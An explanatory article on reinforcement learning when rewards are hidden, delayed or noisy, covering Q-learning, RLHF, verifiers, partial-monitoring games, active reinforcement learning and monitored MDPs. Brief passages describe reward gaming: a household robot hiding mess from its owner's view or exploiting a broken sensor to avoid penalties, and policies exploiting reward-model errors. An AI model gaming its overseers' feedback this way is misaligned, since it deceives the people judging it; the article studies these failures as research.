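# Reinforcement learning when the reward is hidden, delayed or noisy

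## What reward is, and the ways an agent can fail to see it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that score well. Engineers have used the method to build systems that play games and control robots, and companies use it to turn raw language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT.

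Textbook theory assumes that the agent sees every reward, correctly and at once. In a video game this is easy, because the game keeps score. Elsewhere a person or an instrument has to supply the reward, but people leave the room, sensors break, and some results take months to show. When that happens, the agent has little else to learn from. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore noted in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) that after each action the agent learns its reward and its new situation, but is not told which action would have been best in the long run.

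### The standard model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "on below 70°, off otherwise". At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random and the temperature swings wildly, but through trial and error the thermostat settles on a sensible policy.

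A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the radiator stays hot for ten minutes after the heater goes off, the current temperature and action aren't enough to predict the next temperature, so the designer has to add the radiator's heat to the state.

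The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. A worked example in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets γ to 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

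### Where a reward enters the learning

Q-learning, one of the most common learning algorithms, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each time the agent acts, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′, the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

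The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Take the thermostat with every entry at 0, α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and suppose that a step of heating warms the room by 2°. At 67° the agent turns the heater on, the room reaches 69°, and the reward is 1:

Q(67°, on) = 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

Some time later the room is at 65°. The agent turns the heater on, the room reaches 67°, and the reward is 0, but the table now has a good entry for 67°:

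Q(65°, on) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225

This is how earlier actions get credit for rewards that arrive later. Errors in the rewards also spread back to earlier actions. If a faulty thermometer had turned the first reward into a 0, both entries would have stayed at 0, even though only one of the two rewards was false.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the conditions under which the table ends up correct: the agent must try every action in every state repeatedly, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and the rewards must have the right average. The last condition matters most here. Noise that averages out slows learning but does no lasting damage. If the rewards are wrong on average, Q-learning still converges, but to the right values for a different task.

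Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, skip the table and adjust the policy directly. With J for the expected return and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the basic formula is

∇J = E [ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make the action taken at time t more likely. The return Gₜ from that time on determines how far to move, and a negative return reverses the direction. So a return that is too high makes a bad action more frequent. An error in the return changes the average update if it favours one action over another, but not if it depends only on the state. Lambert describes how engineers steady training by subtracting from every return a baseline that depends only on the state.

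Both formulas use whatever number reaches the learner. The true reward measures how well the agent did, whether or not anyone sees it. The observed reward is the signal the learner receives in its place. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) illustrate the gap in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* with a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer sees rewards, but its task is unchanged because the supervisor would still give the same ones if present.

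### One robot, five failures

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical household robot that learns its chores from its owner's reactions and from sensors around the home. Such a robot can fail to see its true reward in at least five ways.

The robot spills water on the floor while its owner is out, so she doesn't react. The spill is as bad as it would have been in front of her, so the true reward is negative, but the observed reward is missing. Parisi and colleagues explain that this can't be treated as just a delay, because the penalty may never arrive. The water may dry before she returns, or the robot may spill only where she never looks.

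The owner is home but busy, and each question takes a minute of her time. The robot can get any verdict it asks for, but it has to work out which ones are worth asking for.

The owner gives a single verdict at the end of the month. The verdict may be perfectly accurate, but by then the robot has washed the dishes sixty times and mopped the floor eight times, and it has to divide one number among all of those actions. Kaelbling and colleagues call this difficulty the biggest problem facing a reinforcement-learning agent. Ordinary MDPs contain a mild form of it (the thermostat heats at 65° for the sake of a reward two steps later), but there each reward at least arrives with the step that earned it.

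The owner mistakes a floor wet from a spill for a freshly mopped one and praises the robot. The observed reward is wrong, and the robot can't tell that from the number alone.

The owner sees only the kitchen. If the robot clears the counters by dumping everything in the hallway, she misjudges the evening's work even though she judges the kitchen correctly. This is worse than an occasional misreading because the error depends on what the robot does. A policy that moves the mess out of view earns a higher observed reward than one that leaves it on the counter, so training pushes towards moving it.

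### A missing reward is neither zero nor sparse

The Q-learning formula includes a reward r, so the programmer has to choose a value for it when the agent sees no reward. Parisi and colleagues show that using zero can lead the agent to learn the wrong policy. In their example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and sees its reward for a move only if it asks for monitoring, which carries no penalty. The best policy is to go back and forth between B and C, which yields a total of 0. The trip between A and B includes a move with a negative reward. An agent that treats unseen rewards as zero can skip monitoring on that move, calculate a total of 2 for the trip, and settle on it instead.

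A household robot trained this way would treat every action in an empty house as equally good, and could use a broken sensor to avoid bad marks. Skipping the update whenever the reward is missing does not solve the problem either, because the agent never learns about actions it takes only when unobserved. A better idea is to learn a model of the reward from the cases where the agent sees it, and use that model to fill in the rest. This can work, but only if the agent reaches enough situations where it can see the reward.

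Researchers also distinguish missing rewards from sparse ones. In a sparse-reward problem, almost every reward is zero and an informative one comes rarely, perhaps only when the whole task is complete. The agent still sees every reward, so it knows when a step earned nothing, whereas it can't tell what a step earned if the reward is missing. The usual remedy for sparse rewards is to give the agent a bonus for visiting rare or surprising states. This may well help a robot find the rooms where its owner is watching, but the robot can't learn from the bonus whether spilling water is bad.

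*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to show that hidden rewards are a different problem from rare ones. The agent starts at the left end, near a small coin, and a large coin lies at the far right. The agent receives a coin's reward whenever it collects the coin, but sees that reward only if it has first pressed a button, which is penalized. Many exploration methods rely on optimism, which means treating untested actions as if they were as good as the evidence allows. An optimistic agent walks to the small coin because it is closer, sees no reward, and so has no reason to lower its high estimate. It then does the same again. Adding more visible rewards doesn't solve this. If every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin, the agent has plenty of informative rewards, but it still takes the small coin because that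 ends the penalties soonest. The rewards for the two coins remain hidden.

### Hidden rewards and hidden states

An older theory deals with agents that can't fully observe the state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives observations that give only partial information about the state. For example, a robot in a maze may see a door that looks the same as doors in several other places. The standard approach is to keep a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state given everything seen so far, and to update it by Bayes' rule after every observation. In principle, the agent needs only the belief state to act optimally, but computing it and the resulting policy is intractable except in small problems. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state.

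A robot with a hidden reward knows exactly which room of a house it is in and can explore systematically, but it has no way to judge its actions. Parisi and colleagues point out that one can also define a model in which neither states nor rewards are fully visible.

Formally, the distinction disappears if we treat the unknown reward function as one more hidden part of the state, because the problem then becomes a POMDP. But Bayes' rule changes a belief only when an observation bears on it. If nothing the robot sees depends on how bad a spill is, its belief about how bad spills are will never change.

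### Learning slowly and not being able to learn

Regret is how much less true reward the learner earns, on average, than an agent that acts optimally from the start. If a robot that already knew the house would earn 100 in its first month and the learner earns 80, the regret is 20. Because regret is based on true reward, mistakes in an empty house add to it.

Identifiability concerns whether unlimited feedback would determine the true reward, or at least the best policy. Kazemipour and colleagues give an example in which an agent can go up to a pile of gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something whose value it can never observe, either another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent's experience is the same whichever is on the left, so it can never learn whether going left is better than taking the gold. Its regret therefore cannot level off in both worlds, because always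 taking the gold loses reward on every trip if the treasure is there, and always going left does so if the snake is.

Some gaps in identifiability are harmless. If the unseen prize had been certain to be worth less than the gold, the agent could have acted optimally without knowing the prize's exact value.

### Rewards from comparisons and from checkers

Nobody can write down a reward function for most of what people want from a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, estimates one from human judgments. In Lambert's account, it has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, a second network that scores each output. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores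 highly. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established this procedure, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third.

The link between scores and choices is the Boltzmann choice rule, which the language-model literature usually calls the Bradley–Terry model. For two trajectories A and B (a trajectory is the full record of states and actions in an episode), with returns G(A) and G(B),

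P(A preferred to B) = σ(G(A) − G(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid, an S-shaped function written σ, turns the difference between two returns into a probability. Equal returns give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the comparisons can't identify the absolute level of the reward. This is harmless when the model only has to choose among answers to one prompt. The rule also assumes that raters err often on close calls, seldom on clear ones, and never consistently in one direction, which is not true of an owner who sees only the kitchen.

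With language models, the trajectory is usually a single exchange. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, the score arrives at the end, and there is no discounting. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), not to be confused with Lambert's book of the same main title, describes this simplification as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which actions earn rewards but do not influence the next situation. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human preferences and the policy will exploit its mistakes if it can. The reward model also scores any text, including kinds that no rater ever judged, so the learner cannot tell from the score alone where human feedback is missing.

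Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. It suits mathematics and code, where the verifier can compare a result with a known solution or run a test. According to Lambert, the developers of the open language model Tülu 3 used RLVR in a small final training stage, on roughly 10,000 prompts, to improve skills such as mathematics, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then made it a large-scale stage in training its reasoning model R1.

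In a common version of the procedure, the model writes several answers to the same problem, the verifier marks each with 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each mark with the average of the others. If the model writes four answers and the verifier accepts one, the accepted answer gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1 in the policy-gradient formula, and each rejected answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The update makes the accepted answer more likely and the other three less likely. Verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and if that happened here, the weights would be the same.

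## Paying to learn a payoff: partial monitoring and active reinforcement learning

The simplest models of a learner that must give up reward to get feedback, like the robot with the busy owner, leave out the state, so the learner's actions don't affect later rounds. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, give the example of a grower who wants to avoid selling rotten apples. The grower can either bite each apple to check whether it is rotten or sell it unchecked. Selling a rotten apple brings a loss of 1, and so does biting a healthy one, because it can no longer be sold. The grower gets no feedback on the apples sold, so learns only from the ones bitten.

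### Games in which the learner doesn't see its score

Apple tasting is a small example of partial monitoring. A partial-monitoring game consists of two tables, each with a row for every action and a column for every outcome. The loss matrix gives the loss for each action under each outcome (a loss is a reward with the sign reversed). The feedback matrix gives the symbol the learner sees. The learner knows both tables. In each round, the learner picks a row while the environment picks a column. The learner then sees the symbol for that row and column, but not the column itself or the loss.

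For apple tasting, the two matrices side by side are:

| Action | Loss: rotten | Loss: healthy | Feedback: rotten | Feedback: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1 | 0 | a | a |
| Taste | 0 | 1 | b | c |

The letters are arbitrary, and a row is informative only if it shows different letters for different outcomes. Selling produces an "a" either way, so it gives the orchard no information about the outcome.

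In label-efficient prediction, an email filter marks each message as spam or legitimate, or asks the user for the right label. A wrong guess costs 1, and so does every request:

| Action | Loss: spam | Loss: legitimate | Feedback: spam | Feedback: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 1 | 1 | a | b |
| Guess "spam" | 0 | 1 | c | c |
| Guess "legitimate" | 1 | 0 | d | d |

Both games have one action that reveals the outcome. Tasting is the right action when the apple is rotten, but asking the user never gives the smallest loss, since even a coin flip would lose only 1/2 on average.

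In these games, regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from playing the best single action in every round. The minimax regret is the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee, on average over its own random choices, against the worst possible sequence of outcomes.

### Four rates and nothing in between

One might expect the minimax regret to grow at all sorts of rates, depending on how much the feedback reveals. In fact there are only four. For a game with finitely many actions and outcomes, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the classification theorem gives:

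| Class | Condition | Minimax regret over T rounds | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best under every outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 |

To halve its average regret per round, the learner needs four times as many rounds in an easy game, such as apple tasting, and eight times as many in a hard game, such as label-efficient prediction.

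The theorem took almost two decades to complete. In 2001 Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed that regret either grows in proportion to T or can be kept to about T^(3/4). Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered the second rate to T^(2/3) in 2006, and showed that no algorithm can improve on it in a variant of label-efficient prediction. Antos and colleagues classified almost all games with two outcomes. In *Partial monitoring*, Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes. When an adversary picks the outcomes, however, their result excludes "degenerate" games, such as those with an action that can tie for best but is never the only best action. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) extended the classification to these games in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*.

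### Why a close comparison can be cheap or expensive

To choose well, the learner only needs to estimate the differences between the actions' losses. The loss from selling an apple is 1 more than the loss from tasting it if the apple is rotten, and 1 less if it is healthy. The orchard can score each tasted apple +1 if it is rotten and −1 if it is healthy, and the average score estimates how much worse selling is than tasting. If the orchard tastes a random tenth of the apples, it multiplies each score by ten so that the total is right on average for the whole crop.

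Lattimore and Szepesvári call two actions a and b globally observable if there is a number v for every combination of action and symbol such that, for every outcome i,

Σ v(k, H(k, i)) = L(a, i) − L(b, i)

Here L is the loss matrix, H is the feedback matrix, and the sum runs over all actions k. The learner may need a third action to compare a with b. Local observability also requires v to be zero except for a, b and any action that is optimal whenever both a and b are. A game is globally or locally observable if the corresponding condition holds for every pair of neighbouring actions. Roughly, two actions are neighbours if the mixes of outcomes for which one is optimal border those for which the other is optimal.

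The orchard's +1 and −1 satisfy the local condition because they come from tasting, which is one of the two actions being compared. For the email filter, the loss from guessing "spam" minus the loss from guessing "legitimate" is −1 for spam and +1 for legitimate mail. Each guess shows the same symbol for both kinds of mail, so no numbers assigned to those symbols can reproduce this difference. The filter has to ask the user, which has a loss of 1 even when the two guesses tie at an expected loss of 1/2. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable.

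This difference produces the two rates. Suppose the best two actions differ by ε in average loss. Telling them apart takes about 1/ε² informative rounds, because the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. In apple tasting, each informative round adds at most ε to the regret, so the whole comparison adds about 1/ε. Choosing the wrong action in all T rounds gives a regret of εT. In the worst case these two amounts are equal, which happens at ε = 1/√T and gives a regret of about √T. With a million apples, this happens when 50.05% of them are rotten.

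For the email filter, an informative round adds about half a unit of loss, however close the two guesses are in average loss. Suppose 50.5% of a million messages are spam. Always guessing "spam" then beats always guessing "legitimate" by 0.01 per message. Identifying the better guess takes about 10,000 requests, which add a loss of about 5,000. Without them, the filter may use the worse guess and lose 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. In general, if the guesses differ by ε per message over T messages, the worst case is where 1/ε² equals εT, so ε is about T^(−1/3) and the regret is about T^(2/3).

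Bartók and colleagues use the same idea to prove that no algorithm can do better. They start from a mix of outcomes at which two neighbouring actions tie, then shift it slightly, by an amount proportional to T^(−1/3), to favour one or the other. The actions that are optimal at the tie produce the same feedback under both shifts, so an algorithm can tell the shifts apart only by taking an action with higher expected loss. It must either incur that extra loss often or risk frequently choosing the wrong neighbour.

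### When the price changes the class

The loss incurred to get information can determine whether a game is easy or hard. Lattimore and Szepesvári let the email filter answer "don't know" for a loss of c, after which it sees the correct label. If c is above 1/2, regret grows as T^(2/3). If c is positive but no more than 1/2, regret grows only as √T. When the mail is evenly mixed, "don't know" then loses no more than a guess, so the filter can collect labels at no extra loss. At exactly 1/2, the game is one of the degenerate ones. If c is 0, the filter can answer "don't know" forever and have no regret. Raising c from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore slows learning much more than raising it from 0.6 to 0.8.

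If the filter can't ask, it never learns anything, and the game is hopeless. But a game can be hopeless even if the learner gets a lot of feedback. Bartók and colleagues give an example with two actions and six outcomes. The first action has a loss of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 depending on the outcome, and the second has a loss of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The learner can identify the first four outcomes from the feedback, but sees the same symbol for the fifth and sixth. Suppose outcome 1 occurs in 45% of rounds and the ambiguous symbol appears in the other 55%. If that symbol always stands for outcome 5, the first action is better by 0.6 per round. If it always stands for outcome 6, the second action is better by 0.5. The learner sees the same feedback in both cases, so playing more rounds won't help it find the better action.

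Setting a price for a product is a hard game if the vendor learns only whether each customer buys. In Bartók and colleagues' version, the vendor loses the difference if the customer would have paid more, and a fixed amount if the customer doesn't buy. The vendor can compare two adjacent prices by charging only those two. But comparing the lowest price with the third-lowest requires also charging the one in between, even when that price does worse than both. Otherwise the vendor can't distinguish customers who would pay only the lowest price from those who would pay the second-lowest.

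Their algorithm for randomly drawn outcomes, CBP, estimates the differences between neighbouring actions and drops an action once the evidence against it is strong enough. If two non-adjacent prices tie exactly, the evidence never becomes strong enough, and the algorithm could go on charging the bad price between them forever. CBP therefore limits such purely informative actions to a number that grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds so far. In the worst case, its regret grows at the T^(2/3) rate, but if the mix of customers stays away from ties between non-adjacent prices, regret grows only as about √T, and the vendor doesn't have to know this in advance.

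Researchers have since found the same rates outside finite tables. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) derives the four classes for games with finitely many actions whose losses depend linearly on an unknown parameter, but leaves open the full classification of games with a continuous range of actions. *Apple Tasting* (2023) covers learners that choose among many rules for predicting an item's label. Their regret still grows as √T, up to a logarithmic factor, and also with the square root of the Littlestone dimension, a measure of the rule set's complexity.

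### What one look is worth

These rates describe very long games and ignore constants, which matter to anyone who pays for each observation. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, imagine a trial of two cheap medical treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but the standard theory doesn't account for that cost.

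Active reinforcement learning includes the cost of observing rewards in the agent's objective. At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to pay a fixed price c to see the reward, which it earns either way. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) begins with bandits, which are problems without states in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown average payoffs. An ordinary bandit, where the agent sees the reward of every arm it pulls, is an easy game. Charging for observations makes it hard, because each observation used to compare two arms costs c, even when their average payoffs are nearly equal.

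Suppose an agent has 100 pulls left and two arms. The safe arm always yields 0.4. The unknown arm yields either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, with equal probability. The agent collects every reward but must pay 2 to see one. If it never looks, its best plan is to pull the unknown arm every time, for an expected total of 100 × 0.5 = 50. Suppose it instead pays to see the reward of its first pull of the unknown arm. If the reward is 1, it stays with that arm and collects 100. If the reward is 0, it switches to the safe arm and collects 99 × 0.4 = 39.6. The average is 69.8, or 67.8 after paying for the look. Looking is therefore worthwhile up to a price of 69.8 − 50 = 19.8.

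By the same calculation, a look with n pulls left is worth 0.2 × (n − 1). At a price of 2, the agent should look if it has at least 12 pulls left and should not if it has 10 or fewer. At 11 it is indifferent. A pull without a look teaches the agent nothing and leaves it fewer pulls in which to use anything it learns later, so waiting only makes a look less valuable. Krueger and colleagues conclude that an optimal bandit agent does all its looking at the start and then stops for good.

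The value of looking also depends on whether the result could change the agent's choice. If the safe arm's reward were 0, the agent could pull the unknown arm whatever it saw, so looking would have no value even though the agent would be just as uncertain.

Noisy rewards make the calculation harder. Suppose the unknown arm gives a payoff of either 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is equally likely to be 60% or 30%. Its expected payoff is 0.45, so the agent prefers it to the safe arm at 0.4. After one look that shows a 0, the expected payoff drops to about 0.41, which is still above 0.4, so one look can't change the decision and has no value. After two looks that both show a 0, it drops to about 0.37, and the agent should switch. Looking on both of the first two pulls is worth about 0.8 in total over 100 pulls. An agent that considers only the next look will never start looking, even if each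 look would reduce its total payoff only slightly.

This is why Krueger and colleagues reject greedy rules that value each observation separately. Optimism doesn't work either, because an optimistic agent plans as if its estimates were known to be true, so it has no reason to gather information. An exact solution exists for arms with rewards of 0 or 1, but the computation grows as n^(2K) for n pulls and K arms. For 100 pulls and three arms, that is on the order of a trillion steps.

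They propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many looks in a row would bring the second-best arm level with the best, and multiplies that number by the price of a look. It keeps looking while this total is less than an adjustable factor times the expected loss from committing to the current best arm now, and then it commits.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 pulls, with a cost of 2 or 50 for each observation of the reward. It never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it handled the change in cost better. Some of the other methods ignored the cost, so they sometimes did badly. On a six-armed bandit, the heuristic did slightly better than stopping observations at a preset time, and it was much less sensitive to the value of its adjustable factor.

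### Which rewards to look at

In an MDP, the agent also has to decide which states' rewards to query. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so a reward attached to that board can't affect any choice of move. Krueger and colleagues call such states unavoidable, and the agent should never query their rewards. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small mazes, each with a single fork. In Late Fork, the agent walks down a corridor and chooses only at the end, so it should query rewards only at the fork. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and leads to different corridors, so all the rewards along them matter.

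Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing a reward by comparing two imaginary agents, one that knows the reward and one that doesn't, in an environment drawn from the real agent's current beliefs. The difference in their returns, multiplied by the number of episodes left and divided by the penalty for each look, sets how often the agent should look at that reward. Before each episode, another of their methods simulates different limits on the number of looks per action and picks the limit that does best.

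Krueger and colleagues tested these methods for 4,096 episodes, subtracting either 1 or 10 from the return for each look at a reward. The agents already knew how actions lead from state to state. In a "long Y", a corridor that forks near its end, the methods that value each reward separately did better because they didn't look at rewards in the corridor. On a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same methods earned higher returns but lost more than the gain to looks, so the simulated limits did better overall. When each look subtracted 10, never looking did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues caution that these experiments are not a rigorous test.

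Schulze and Evans take a more general approach and treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. A look then becomes an ordinary action that subtracts c from the agent's total reward and moves it to a state in which it knows more. An agent that planned perfectly in this larger problem would choose exactly the right looks. The problem is far too large to solve exactly, so they use Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and favours the actions that turn out well.

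BAMCP, an existing planner of this kind, hardly ever chose to look at the reward. Beyond the part of the future that it searched carefully, its simulated agent acted on what the real agent had already learned and ignored anything it had seen within the simulation. Looking in the simulation therefore incurred a penalty and brought little benefit. As a result, the real agent didn't look, and its knowledge never improved. Schulze and Evans' version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated agent keep learning during each simulation and runs several simulations from each new point before deciding which actions to explore further.

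They compared BAMCP++ and BAMCP on a bandit with arms that give a reward 20% and 80% of the time, where each look at the reward subtracts 0.5 from the return. With more than about 15 pulls, BAMCP++ mostly came close to the return from always pulling the better arm, minus the deduction for three looks. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. With 15 pulls, BAMCP++ also had trouble, and after 100,000 simulations it still gave not looking on the first pull a higher estimated value than looking. Looking increases the return here only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures contain mistakes.

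Schulze and Evans also tested BAMCP++ on larger problems against two simpler learners. First-N looks at each action the first N times it comes up, and the other uses a version of the mind-changing heuristic. Average returns were as follows, with the longer of the tested versions of each fork:

| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
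| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random problems without querying the reward more often than First-N, so it probably chose its queries better. It fell behind when the number of episodes rose to 50. In the longest task it had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations as before, and it found good plans less often. First-N wastes queries at the start, but with more episodes it has longer to make up for them.

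The test problems also suited First-N. All the rewards were 0 or 1, so none was extremely noisy, and Schulze and Evans had tuned N on similar problems. If one action's rewards had a variance of 1 and another's a variance of 1,000, no single N would suit both.

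## Rewards shown only under some conditions: monitored decision processes

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty. A household robot often has less control. To see its reward, it may have to wait until its owner comes home, or switch on a sensor in another room before it starts a task. Parisi and colleagues designed the monitored MDP for such cases. It divides the agent's world into an environment, where the task takes place, and a monitor, the process that determines whether the agent sees its reward.

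### An environment and a monitor

The environment and the monitor each have their own states, actions and rewards. For the robot, the environment state covers the dishes, the floor and the robot's position. The monitor state covers whether the owner is home and which sensors are on. At each step the agent sees both states and picks an action for each, for instance "mop" and "ask for a verdict". Three numbers follow:

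- rᵉ, the environment reward, which depends only on the environment's state and action
- rᵐ, the monitor reward, which depends only on the monitor's state and action, and which the agent always sees
- r̂ᵉ, which the agent sees in place of rᵉ, and which is either a number or a blank, written ⊥

The agent has to maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, although it sees only r̂ᵉ and rᵐ. The monitor reward rᵐ is often negative, such as a penalty for asking a question or using battery power, but it can be zero or positive.

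The environment can change the monitor's state. If the robot rolls into the kitchen, where the camera is, it will see rewards it would have missed in the hallway. But the monitor has no effect on the environment. Switching off the camera doesn't change how wet the floor is or the value of rᵉ.

Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which asking for the reward always reveals it and always carries the same penalty, and partial monitoring covers games without states. Every monitored MDP has an optimal policy, because optimality depends on the actual rewards whether or not the agent sees them, but finding that policy is difficult.

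### When the agent can find the best policy

Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy if there are finitely many states and actions and three conditions hold. First, every combination of environment state and monitor state must be reachable from every other, so that an agent that never stops exploring keeps trying every action in every combination. Second, every environment reward must be visible under some setting of the monitor. Third, the monitor must be truthful, showing either the actual reward or a blank.

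Their proof uses ordinary Q-learning with one addition, a table R(sᵉ, aᵉ) that holds the average of the rewards seen so far for each environment state and action. The update takes its reward from this table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a include both the environment and the monitor, but R is indexed only by the environment's state and action. If the robot spills water in front of its owner and sees −10, the table stores −10 for spilling. When the robot later spills water in an empty house, the reward is hidden, but the update still uses the stored −10. Under the three conditions, the agent sees every reward infinitely often, so the averages in R approach the true averages and the method becomes Q-learning on an ordinary MDP.

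Parisi and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones on a grid of nine cells, where the goal gives 1, penalty cells give −10, and each request for monitoring gives −0.2. An agent that treated blank rewards as zero walked through the penalty cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring only just before reaching the goal. An agent that skipped the update whenever the reward was blank learned to ask for monitoring at every step, because it learned values only for monitored moves.

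They also tried keeping separate Q-tables for environment and monitor rewards and adding the two to choose an action. This worked when the agent requested monitoring, but failed when it had to use a button to switch monitoring on and off. In one corner, the action with the highest value in the environment table was going down, the safe route. In the monitor table it was going right, through the penalty cells, because that ended the episode sooner and so limited the negative monitor rewards. When the tables were added, walking into the wall had the highest value.

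The agent with the reward table found the best policy in all three versions of the grid. An agent that saw every reward learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

### Why an optimistic agent never presses the button

The proof assumes that the agent explores everything forever, but a practical agent needs a rule for where to go next. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses the corridor with two coins to show why optimism, the most popular rule, can fail.

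Suppose the corridor has six cells and the agent starts in the second. A small coin worth 0.1 lies in the first cell and a large coin worth 1 in the sixth, and collecting either one ends the episode. Pressing the button takes no time, gives a reward of −0.2, and makes the coin's reward visible for that episode. With γ at 0.9, the small coin is worth 0.1 at the start, and the large coin is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 because it is three steps further away.

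An optimistic agent begins by assuming that each coin is worth 1, the highest reward possible. If it already knows what the button costs, it has four plans to compare:

| Plan | Optimistic estimate | Actual return | What the agent sees at the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, no button | 1 | 0.1 | Blank |
| Left, with button | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right, no button | 0.729 | 0.729 | Blank |
| Right, with button | 0.529 | 0.529 | 1 |

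The agent goes left without pressing the button. It receives 0.1 but sees a blank, so its estimate for the left coin stays at 1, and it starts the next episode with the same four estimates. After 1,000 episodes it has collected 100, while the best plan would have collected 729. Pressing the button once on the way to the left coin would have lowered the estimate for that coin to 0.1, and the agent would have gone right from then on. It never presses the button because, by its estimates, doing so only lowers the return by 0.2.

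Posterior sampling is another common exploration rule. The agent keeps a probability for each way the world might be, draws one of these worlds at random, and follows the best plan for it. Suppose the agent knows that one coin is worth 1 and the other 0.1, and gives each arrangement a probability of 50%. It goes left if it draws the world with the large coin on the left, and right otherwise. Neither plan includes pressing the button, because the large coin's location is already fixed in the drawn world. So the probabilities never change, and the agent keeps going left in half of all episodes, for an average of about 0.41.

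According to Parisi and colleagues, posterior sampling can get stuck when the informative action is a bad choice in every world the agent still considers possible. Some methods give information a value of its own, which can justify taking that action, but they often require belief calculations that are intractable even for small problems.

### Heading for whatever the agent has tried least

Directed Exploration-Exploitation, the method that Parisi and colleagues propose instead, takes rewards out of exploration altogether. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, again treating the environment and monitor together. At every step t it does the following:

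1. It finds the state-action pair with the lowest count N and makes that pair its goal. A fixed order breaks ties, so the agent keeps the same goal until it gets there.
2. It calculates log t / N.
3. If the result is above a threshold, it takes a step towards the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value.

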